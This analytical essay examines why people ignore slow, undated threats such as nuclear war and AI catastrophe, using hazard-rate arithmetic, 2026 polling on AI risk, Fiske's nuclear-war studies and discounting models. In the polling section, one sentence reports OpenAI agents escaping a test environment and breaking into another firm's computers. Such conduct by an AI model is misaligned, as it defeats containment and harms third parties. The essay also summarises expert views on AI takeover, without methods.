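# Why people ignore slow-arriving technological threats to themselves, and when it is rational

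## What does it mean to ignore an undated threat, and when is that a mistake?

A person can think it quite likely that some technology will one day ruin or kill them, have no idea when, and go on much as before, keeping the same job, pension contributions and summer plans. People have lived this way with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and many now do so with the automation of their work or the possibility that advanced AI systems will escape human control.

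An undated threat is a harm that someone judges likely but whose timing nobody can specify. Most dangers people prepare for have at least a rough date. A mortgage payment is due on a known day, and mortality tables give people a fair idea of the decade in which they will die, though not the day. No such table exists for nuclear war.

### Five per cent a year

It is useful to describe an undated threat by its hazard rate, the chance that it strikes in the next period given that it has not struck yet. Suppose the rate is a constant 5% a year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.95, and the chance of getting through two is 0.95 × 0.95. In general, with a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance that the harm has come by the end of year $n$ is $1-(1-h)^n$. At 5% a year, that chance is about 40% after ten years and reaches 50% after about 13.5 years.

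Yet no single year in this run ever looks alarming. Each January the odds are 19 to 1 that nothing will happen before the next one, and a person who says "not this year" every time will be right 19 times, on average, before being wrong once. The average wait is 20 years. (Oddly, the likeliest single year for the harm is always the coming one, since for it to strike in any later year the years before must pass quietly.)

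| Hazard rate per year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years | Even odds reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 346 years |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 69 years |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 6.6 years |

The Stanford professor Martin Hellman applies this reasoning to nuclear war in *Rethinking National Security*. He writes that even if the risk of a third world war were only 1 in 500 each year, a child born today would face a risk close to 1 in 6 over an 80-year life. (Compounding gives about 15%, nearer to 1 in 7, but the difference barely affects his point.) In a later chapter on the same subject, Hellman assumes a risk of 1% a year and an 85-year life, and finds that the child would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. The formula gives a 57% chance.

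Years without harm are weaker evidence of safety than they feel. Someone who starts out thinking annual risks of 5% and 1% are equally likely should still put about 40% on the higher one after ten years without the harm. The eight decades since 1945 don't refute Hellman's 1% estimate either, because at that rate there is a 45% chance of going 80 years without nuclear war.

A constant rate is a simplification. Treaties and crises move the real rate for nuclear war up and down, and the rate for an AI catastrophe could rise steeply as the systems improve. When the rate is rising, a calm past is an even poorer guide to future risk.

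### Belief, worry and action

Someone who seems to ignore a threat may not believe it is likely, may not worry about it, or may not act against it. Belief, worry and action can each occur without the others more easily than one might expect.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He may be wrong, but he isn't ignoring the threat, because he doesn't believe in it. That opinion is enough to explain his calm.

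The journalist Paul Wells (2026) writes in *Driverless* that he had been "distractedly" reading about AI and its risks like everybody else until a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 made the matter feel "more real and urgent". The danger became more salient to him, meaning that it came to mind more readily and more often, but he doesn't report learning of a new one.

People can also worry about a threat without doing much about it. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at leading AI laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Their distress doesn't show whether any of them acted to reduce the danger. Plenty of people also act without worrying, such as those who renew their fire insurance every year and never think about fire.

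Some writers take a person's failure to act on a threat as proof that the person doesn't believe in it. One such argument is about Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. He has warned publicly that AI may soon take over. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) asks why AI researchers like him wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they truly believed that their company's products could wipe out humanity.

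This argument has some merit, since what people do when it requires some sacrifice is better evidence of what they think than what they say in public. But the inference works only if the action they didn't take would have helped and they had nothing better to do. Tearing out the wiring at one company leaves the others running. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano is asking AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and he admits that few people share this view. One can doubt that a board seat is the best use of his abilities, but it is hard to say he is ignoring the problem.

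So to ignore a threat, in the sense that calls for explanation, is to believe in it while worry, action or both are missing.

### Four tests

Whether ignoring a threat is a mistake depends on four questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Is the belief accurate?
2. Is the person's attention well spent?
3. Could action help?
4. Does the choice fit the person's own goals over time?

Forecasts of a catastrophe that can happen at most once are hard to check, because there is no record to score them against. The best available substitute is people's record on related questions. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated its speed the most. The general public had also underestimated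 it, and AI experts had done so by less. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives an example in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. These results don't measure how likely a disaster is, but they do suggest that a vague feeling that powerful AI is a long way off deserves less trust than it usually gets.

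Thinking about a threat is worthwhile when a person might learn something that could change what they do. Someone who has already decided how to live with the risk of nuclear war gains little from reading about missiles every evening, and loses time they could use for other things.

Action can make a harm less likely, or less damaging to the person if it comes. Psychologists call the belief that individual or collective action can change the outcome *efficacy*. Most people can do very little to make a war or a runaway AI system less likely, but they may be able to greatly reduce the damage to themselves when the threat is to their income.

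Someone who cares much more about the next five years than about the thirty after them makes no mistake by living accordingly. The mistake is making a series of choices that they would never have agreed to as a whole. Undated threats invite this because they have no deadline. If the hazard rate is constant, the case for acting is equally strong every year, so an excuse for waiting that was good enough one year will be good enough the next.

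A person can estimate an undated threat correctly and still make a mistake by putting off preparing for it. Suppose a 45-year-old translator correctly believes that software has a 5% chance each year of ending her paid work. She has stopped reading articles about AI, which is reasonable because she is already convinced. She intends to take an evening course that would qualify her for other work, but each January she decides that another year of free evenings is worth a 5% risk. Over ten years, this gives her a 40% chance of losing her work unprepared, a risk she would not have accepted at the start in exchange for ten years of free evenings.

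### Losing a future and living in a worse one

If the translator worried about nuclear war instead and behaved the same way, it would be much harder to say what she was doing wrong, because no evening course would help. Some threats would end a person's future, as nuclear war or a loss of control over AI might. Others would impoverish it, as the automation of their job would. The hazard rate can be the same in both cases while the sensible response is nearly the opposite, because savings are worth most to someone who has lost their income and nothing to someone who is dead. Someone who strongly believes their job will be automated therefore has a reason to save, while someone who strongly believes they will die early in a nuclear war has, if anything, a reason to spend. A person who expects to lose their job to AI and later be killed by it has reasons to do both.

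The line between threats that would end a person's life and threats that would make it much worse is blurrier than the examples suggest. In the lecture that Wells quotes, Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and where a president trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover, but his definition doesn't require it. Hellman's child, likewise, has worse-than-even odds of experiencing a nuclear war, and some people would survive one. For any one person, then, a threat that could be fatal also includes some chance of surviving into a much worse life, where preparation might still help.

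### When nobody knows the rate

All the arithmetic above assumes a known hazard rate, but nobody has a well-supported figure for the threats that matter most. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which no single set of probabilities is well supported because people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the outcomes are or how their actions would affect them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainty.

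Hellman considers annual failure rates for nuclear deterrence ranging from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, a millionfold difference. He regards the lowest rate, which is comparable to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike, as acceptable. He also points out that an estimate accurate to only one or two powers of ten would be enough to tell whether the danger is tolerable.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Robert Lempert, Popper and Bankes, instead recommends considering a very wide range of plausible futures and looking for near-term strategies that hold up in most of them. If the translator's chance of losing her work in any given year could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, her chance of losing it within ten years could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, and a cheap evening course could be worth taking at either end of that range. Choices that look good at one end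 and terrible at the other are harder, and people disagree about which rule to use for them.

### How near is the danger from AI?

AI is still an undated threat, but experts now openly disagree about whether it is still a slow one.

Christiano gave the starkest of the recent warnings. He told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risks" within six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). For most people in the room, he said, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking for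 himself and not for OpenAI's board.

His other quoted figures don't all measure the same thing. The 20% that Wilkins quotes is his estimate for any AI disaster within a year that stops people from living normally, which covers more than a takeover. The "coin flip" in the same article is his estimate for a takeover if the industry builds AI as fast as it can.

Forecasts now also put very capable AI only a few years away, though its arrival is not itself a harm. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years.

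In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research so much that years of progress fit into months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely within three years, and expects that humans will then probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil puts the chance of the speed-up at 10–20%. If the chance is spread evenly over the three years, Kokotajlo's figure gives a hazard rate of at least 21% a year and Erdil's gives 3.5–7%. Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, and his range still includes the 5% used in the worked example, though it is a rate for the speed-up and not for any harm that might follow.

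Some informed people reject the idea that AI threatens humanity. LeCun told a meeting in Seoul in October that AI taking over the world is science fiction, according to the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). He argued that AI advances gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people. He added that today's AI mostly replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. But software development is a big part of AI research. Williams cites an assessment by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. LeCun's argument also doesn't rule out gradual harms, such as the loss of a trade.

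Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He says there is no credible step in the argument that copies of a machine brain could pool what they learn and improve exponentially, but he spends more of the interview on the naivety and vanity of the people raising the alarm. Their motives, even if he is right about them, are very weak evidence of the size of the risk.

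The most careful sceptics claim less. Williams, himself a sceptic, holds that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. He knows of none that settles the matter, so sceptics have to allow that the worried people might be right. Someone in his position still believes in the threat, at a lower probability, so the four tests apply to them too. Distance is also becoming a poor excuse for moderates to ignore the threat. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about when a 5% annual chance would add up to even odds, and most people now in their thirties will still be working then.

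## Do people in fact ignore such threats?

The fullest record of how ordinary people live with a threat that has no known date concerns nuclear war. By 1986, researchers had been asking Americans about it for four decades. That year, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. Most were surveys of adults, and a few were questionnaires or experiments with college students. She found large discrepancies between what people believed and what they felt and did.

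### Nuclear war, 1945 to 1986

Most people thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within the next ten years, but they put the odds over a lifetime much higher. Respondents in Pittsburgh gave an average of one in three, and a Chicago sample gave one in two. Three decades earlier, the average American had put the chance of another world war at 50/50 and assumed it would be nuclear.

"Unlikely this decade" and "one in three in my lifetime" may sound inconsistent, but they fit together. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-three chance works out at a hazard rate of about 1% a year, and at that rate the chance over the next ten years is only about 10%. The people of Pittsburgh had arrived, roughly, at the 1% a year that Hellman assumes in his later chapter. (These were local samples from two cities, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general picture.)

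The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor also rose, from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. In the early 1950s, people talked to interviewers about panic, food shortages and broken transport after an attack, and 68% thought the military would prevent heavy damage or stop the attack altogether. By the 1980s, few expected to live to see the aftermath.

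When interviewers asked what a nuclear war brought to mind, people described ruined cities more than dead or injured people. They used general words such as "destruction" about twice as often as concrete images. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human misery.

People's feelings about such threats are harder to determine. When asked directly about nuclear war, people reported fear, terror and worry, but most didn't think about it often, and the typical adult worried seldom or relatively little. Fiske multiplies the odds people gave of a war by the odds they gave of dying in one, and gets about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. She writes that most people would be considerably upset if their doctor gave them such odds for cancer.

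The comparison is a little unfair. A cancer diagnosis usually concerns the next few years, whereas the odds of nuclear war were spread over a lifetime, and healthy people don't dwell on their sizeable lifetime risk of dying from cancer. Fiske opens with a friend who has a one-third chance of dying from her cancer but seldom worries and goes on with her normal life. Some people call the friend brave and others say she is in denial, and Fiske thinks the average citizen's response to nuclear war can be seen in the same two ways.

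People might also report little worry despite a deeper fear. Therapists found such fear in some people they interviewed at length. But people who seek out a therapist known for peace activism aren't a representative sample of the public, and Fiske knew of no study that had interviewed such a sample at length.

People who were calm also had different reasons for it. In one preliminary survey, some respondents trusted that human goodness would prevent a war. They reported little anxiety and drew no conclusions from this belief about how to live. Others, whom the researchers labelled hedonists, thought war quite probable and took this as a reason for immediate gratification. They were only moderately worried. Another group considered war possible and impossible to prevent, and had decided to work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

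About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, with hardly any difference by sex, age, income or education, though they didn't want their own country to freeze alone. Yet "Most people do nothing", Fiske wrote. Most wrote no letters to newspapers or representatives, joined and funded no organisations, and signed no petitions. Those who did act thought about the issue more often than others, though still only for some minutes a day, and were more confident that citizens could prevent a war.

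Fiske points out that this inaction, which astonished many observers, is quite ordinary, since most people pay little attention to politics and do almost nothing political beyond voting, if that. The studies show that a threat of annihilation didn't raise people's political activity above its usual level, which was close to zero.

### Concern about AI in autumn 2026

The evidence on AI comes mostly from polls, many of them taken over a few weeks in September and October 2026, just after a run of alarming news. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents got out of a test environment during the summer and broke into another firm's computers. A researcher had left the AI company Anthropic because he feared the technology could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and major AI companies were themselves calling for slower development. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*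 (Reuters, 2026) describes these events and reports that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger puts the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade above 10%. That is an annual risk of at least 1%, about what people in Pittsburgh expected for nuclear war.

Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked the most direct question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

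In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given a choice of four paces of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Other pollsters got similar answers to different questions:

- Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. Of these, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more to 73% than keeping a lead over other countries, which 23% put first.
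- Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from mid-September, worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.
- Three-quarters of Americans told CNN's pollsters that the rapid growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, as The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* relates. Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence.
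- According to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% gave that answer to AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC.

These results leave little doubt that most Americans feel uneasy about AI, but they are much weaker evidence that most expect a disaster. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks the chance is 2% can honestly and reasonably say they are somewhat concerned. Headlines blur this difference. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk"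 of that outcome, a description few people would give of something that terrified them.

The number is much smaller when a poll asks about likelihood. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Some of the 46-point gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's may be due to the September news, and some to the difference between registered voters and all adults. I doubt that the news explains most of the gap, because answers to another Quinnipiac question hardly changed over the same months.

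Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in late September 53% did. So the wording probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Going by the likelihood question, about a quarter of American voters saw human extinction through AI as a threat with no date, and many more saw it as a worrying possibility.

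### Whose belief is it?

Fiske found that people's answers about nuclear war hardly varied with political ideology, but answers about AI increasingly do. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

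Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so that progress alone can't explain why only one changed its mind. Liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence or come to distrust the companies and a government they hadn't voted for, and the trend fits either explanation. The split also appears in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

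Opinion about AI is more mixed outside the United States. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup results from 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries. A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 had found people more concerned than excited overall about AI in daily life. The two organisations covered different countries and asked different questions. Neither result is about human survival, and a person can expect great benefits from AI while thinking it might also kill everyone. But plenty of people are calm about AI because they think well of it, which is different from ignoring a threat.

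Pew's survey also gives a rough idea of how much people knew about AI. In the median country, 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about it, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all.

### Agreement that costs nothing

Large majorities in polls show that politicians could regulate without much public resistance, but they are poor evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice for the policy. A respondent who supports safety standards for AI companies gives up nothing by saying so. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower development, but it would appear to affect someone else. The 77% who wanted a nuclear freeze also gave up nothing by saying so, and they wanted it only if the Soviet Union froze its weapons too.

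Pollsters also prompt people to think about the threats they ask about. A respondent asked whether AI could threaten human survival may be considering it for the first time that month, and truthfully reports concern. The Americans Fiske described, who reported terror when asked but seldom worried otherwise, would have looked extremely worried in a Quinnipiac poll.

Some answers also rest on very little knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents averaged 48% correct, about what guessing would achieve. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. People can be right to fear a technology they don't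 understand, but their concern is then mostly a judgement about whom to trust, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Election polls offer a better test, because people asked about their priorities must weigh one concern against another. Americans voted for a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and pollsters spent much of the year asking which issues mattered most to them. The share who named AI ranged from 1% to 35% across polls, depending largely on how many issues a respondent could choose.

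| Poll | Respondents | What they chose | AI | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, 5–14 May | 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts | The one issue that Congress should make a top priority | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| *The Argument*, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Their two top issues | 6% | |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Registered voters | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data-centre construction only) | Iran, 47% |
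| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Any issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), 1% of respondents chose AI in a single-choice question about issues. That is weak evidence that people ignore AI, because such questions leave very small shares for issues outside the top few. The conflict with Iran got only 2%, yet five months later 64% of AP-NORC's respondents counted the Iran war among the most important issues for their vote, though events may have changed some people's minds. Navigator's four earlier surveys, the first in February 2025, did not offer AI as an option.

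AP-NORC's poll gives the most generous estimate of voters' concern about AI. A substantial 35% of adults counted it among the issues that mattered most to their vote, but it came far behind the economy, the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar order at the top among Gallup's voters, led by the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Senior congressional staff had expected AI to rank low. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of them said in April that AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

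*The Argument*'s poll is the most useful of these because it measured belief and priority in the same people. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters therefore held the belief and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who held it. Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% ranked AI in their top two. The published percentages are rounded, so the two rates could easily be the same. Believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a top political issue.

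Jain and his colleagues think voters see the danger as theoretical because it hasn't yet visibly affected their own lives, and expect opinion to move quickly once it does. They compare it with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right. Their guess is reasonable for job losses, but it is less reassuring for a sudden loss of control, because the event that would change people's minds might also be the disaster.

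But people who rank AI low may still worry about it. They choose issues that will affect their vote, and an issue affects a vote only if the candidates differ on it. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults between 6 and 12 July, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who worries about AI but sees no difference between the two candidates in their district has good reason to vote on health care instead. Strict regulation also had similar support in both parties in the Rutgers survey (57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats), so neither party gains an obvious advantage by campaigning on it.

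### Did the concern last?

Several of these polls were taken at the height of the news coverage. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 69% had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and Quinnipiac began interviewing a few days after that survey ended. Concern that depends on news coverage can fade when the coverage does. Fiske reports that after the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack in 1983, nuclear war was on people's minds for several weeks and then receded.

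People were clearly uneasy about AI before September. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened during the year, after improving for two years, and had worsened most among young adults.

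The September warnings had at most a modest measurable effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the series began in March. The margin of error was three points in either direction, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life was about the same in September as in March. In October, AI was still low on AP-NORC's list.

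Only asking the same question again could show whether the 73% who feared for human survival still felt that way by November. All of these polls also came before Christiano's warnings in Toronto. The steady readings suggest a long-standing, moderate dislike of AI that news temporarily increases a little, and they give no reason to think that what happened in September made it a daily concern.

### Which of the three is missing?

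In the nuclear case, the response most clearly missing was action. Fiske could draw on several studies that had asked people directly about letters, donations, memberships and petitions. Comparable figures for AI are scarce, and the autumn polls mostly asked about opinions. The indirect evidence also suggests little action, since an issue that hardly any believers put in their top two is unlikely to draw large protests. But a small movement can grow quickly without showing up in a survey of a thousand people, and these polls don't measure how many Americans have acted.

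The closest thing to resistance is local opposition to AI data centres. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% opposed building one in their own community, and Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who works on the poll, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Neighbours who object have a council to complain to and a building they can stop. But they may well be thinking about noise and electricity bills, so their objections should not count as action against human extinction.

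People do worry about such threats, but less than headlines imply. They worry when someone raises the subject, and there is good evidence that they seldom worried about nuclear war at other times. The best guess is that the same is true of AI, but it remains a guess until someone asks people how often they think about it. People also seem to worry less about effects on themselves than about wider effects. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* found that 67–80% of workers in each Western country it covered weren't worried about what AI would do to their current job.

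Disbelief explains only part of why people ignore such threats. Most Americans in the 1980s thought nuclear war was a real possibility in their lifetimes and expected to die in it. Most Americans in 2026 accept that AI could threaten human survival, and about a quarter of voters thought extinction likely even before the September warnings. The other voters may worry little because they think extinction unlikely, which might be wrong but is consistent. The quarter who thought extinction likely need explaining, because nearly all of them cared more about two other issues.

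## How much do delay and an unknown date reduce the weight of a future harm?

People may stay calm about a catastrophe they expect because they give an outcome less weight the later it comes, which economists call temporal discounting. Some people discount steeply and others hardly at all. Many also discount inconsistently, changing their minds as a date gets closer, and this inconsistency matters more than steepness when a threat has no known date.

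### Steady and unsteady impatience

The standard model, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, is exponential discounting. An outcome $t$ years away has the weight

$$D(t)=e^{-rt}$$

where $r$ is the person's discount rate. At 3% a year, something that will happen in 20 years counts for 0.55 of what it would count for today. At 20% a year it counts for 0.02.

An exponential discounter may be very impatient but never changes their mind just because time has passed. Each extra year of delay removes the same proportion of an outcome's weight, so the relative weight of two future outcomes stays the same as both get nearer in time.

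Real choices often look different. A formula that usually fits them better is hyperbolic discounting:

$$D(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

Here $k$ measures impatience, and the weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences* (Luhmann and Bixter, 2014) describes someone who prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six years, but prefers $100 now to $200 in three years. With $k=0.5$, the formula produces these preferences. Today, the $200 is worth $36 to this person and the $100 is worth $25, so they plan to wait for the $200. Six years later, the $100 is available immediately, while the $200 is still three years off and worth $80, so they take the $100.

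Economists often use a simpler formula, which David Laibson introduced in 1997. Everything that happens today has a weight of 1, and everything later has the weight

$$D(t)=\beta e^{-rt}$$

with $\beta$ below 1. The factor $\beta$ is present bias, an extra weight on costs and pleasures felt now, over and above steady discounting.

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin borrow an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on it on 15 April. When 1 April comes, they tend to put it off. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, and we ignore steady discounting, which hardly matters over a few weeks. In February both tasks are in the future, so they feel like 5.6 and 6.4 hours, and people prefer the earlier date. On 1 April the seven hours are immediate and feel like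 seven, but the eight hours still feel like 6.4.

### The weight of a harm with no date

An undated threat might come tomorrow or in 60 years, so its weight today is an average over all the dates on which it could strike. Take a constant hazard rate $h$. The chance that the harm strikes in a short interval $dt$ around time $t$ is $he^{-ht}dt$, and for a steady discounter a harm at that time has the weight $e^{-rt}$. Adding up all the possible times gives

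$$W=\int_0^\infty he^{-ht}\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{h}{h+r}$$

A weight of 1 means the threat is as bad as the same harm happening today for certain. The table gives the weight for a patient person ($r$ = 3%) and a very impatient one ($r$ = 20%). It also gives the weight if the harm were certain to come on a known date, set at the average wait for that hazard rate.

| Hazard rate per year | Average wait | Unknown date, $r$ = 3% | Known date, $r$ = 3% | Unknown date, $r$ = 20% | Known date, $r$ = 20% |
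|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 0.06 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

For someone who discounts the future at a constant rate, a harm with no date weighs more than one with a fixed date and the same average wait, because it might come soon. People tend to feel the opposite. The difference is large for an impatient person. At a 5% annual hazard rate and a 20% annual discount rate, the undated harm weighs about eleven times as much as one due in exactly 20 years, the average wait at that hazard rate. The undated harm has a 22% chance of striking within five years, and at that discount rate those early years account for most of its weight.

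So steady discounting can't by itself justify ignoring a likely harm. Even the very impatient person should treat a 5% annual threat of losing 100,000 as equivalent to losing 20,000 today. At that hazard rate, the discount rate would have to be 495% a year to bring the weight down to 0.01. Someone that impatient would value next year's salary at less than 1% of the same money today.

The chance that people will die of something else before the harm arrives reduces its weight a little. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows that, for a consistent person, the risk of not being there to experience an outcome adds to the discount rate. If our patient person also has a 1% annual chance of dying from other causes, the weight at a 5% hazard rate falls from 0.63 to 0.56.

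Some harms also stop mattering after a certain age. A 45-year-old who plans to retire at 65 can lose their work to automation only in the next 20 years. Counting only those years, and treating the loss as equally large whenever it comes, gives a weight of about 0.50 at a discount rate of 3%. At 20% the weight stays at 0.20, because someone who discounts at that rate hardly cares about the later years.

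### What a quiet year teaches

All this assumes that the hazard rate is known. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked how people should discount if the rate is constant but unknown to them.

In *Hyperbolic discounting*, Said (2018) uses the chance that a promised reward survives until a given date as the discount factor for that date. A reward with a 60% chance of still being there when its date comes is worth 60% of the same reward today. With a known hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of surviving until time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so discounting is exponential.

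Sozou assumed that the person thinks low hazard rates more plausible than high ones. Specifically, their belief about $\lambda$ before any experience follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$. If $k$ is 5%, they think there is a 63% chance that the true rate is below 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. The chance of surviving to time $t$ is then the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all these possible rates:

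$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is the same hyperbolic formula, but here it comes from averaging over possible hazard rates, without any impatience. The weight falls more slowly at long delays because anything that has survived a long time was probably facing one of the lower rates.

The same reasoning gives a rule for learning from quiet years. After $t$ years without harm, the best estimate of the hazard rate is no longer $k$ but

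$$\frac{k}{1+kt}$$

Someone who starts with an annual risk estimate of 5% should lower it to 3.3% after 10 years without the event and to 2.5% after 20. Someone who put the annual risk of nuclear war at 5% in 1945 would put it at about 1% today, the figure Hellman assumes in his later chapter.

People are therefore right to take some comfort from an uneventful past, but only a limited amount. If the rate is known to be 5%, the patient person's weight is 0.63. Averaging $h/(h+r)$ over Sozou's distribution, which has a mean of 5%, lowers it to 0.50, and ten quiet years then lower it only to 0.42. For the very impatient person, not knowing the rate lowers the weight from 0.20 to 0.17.

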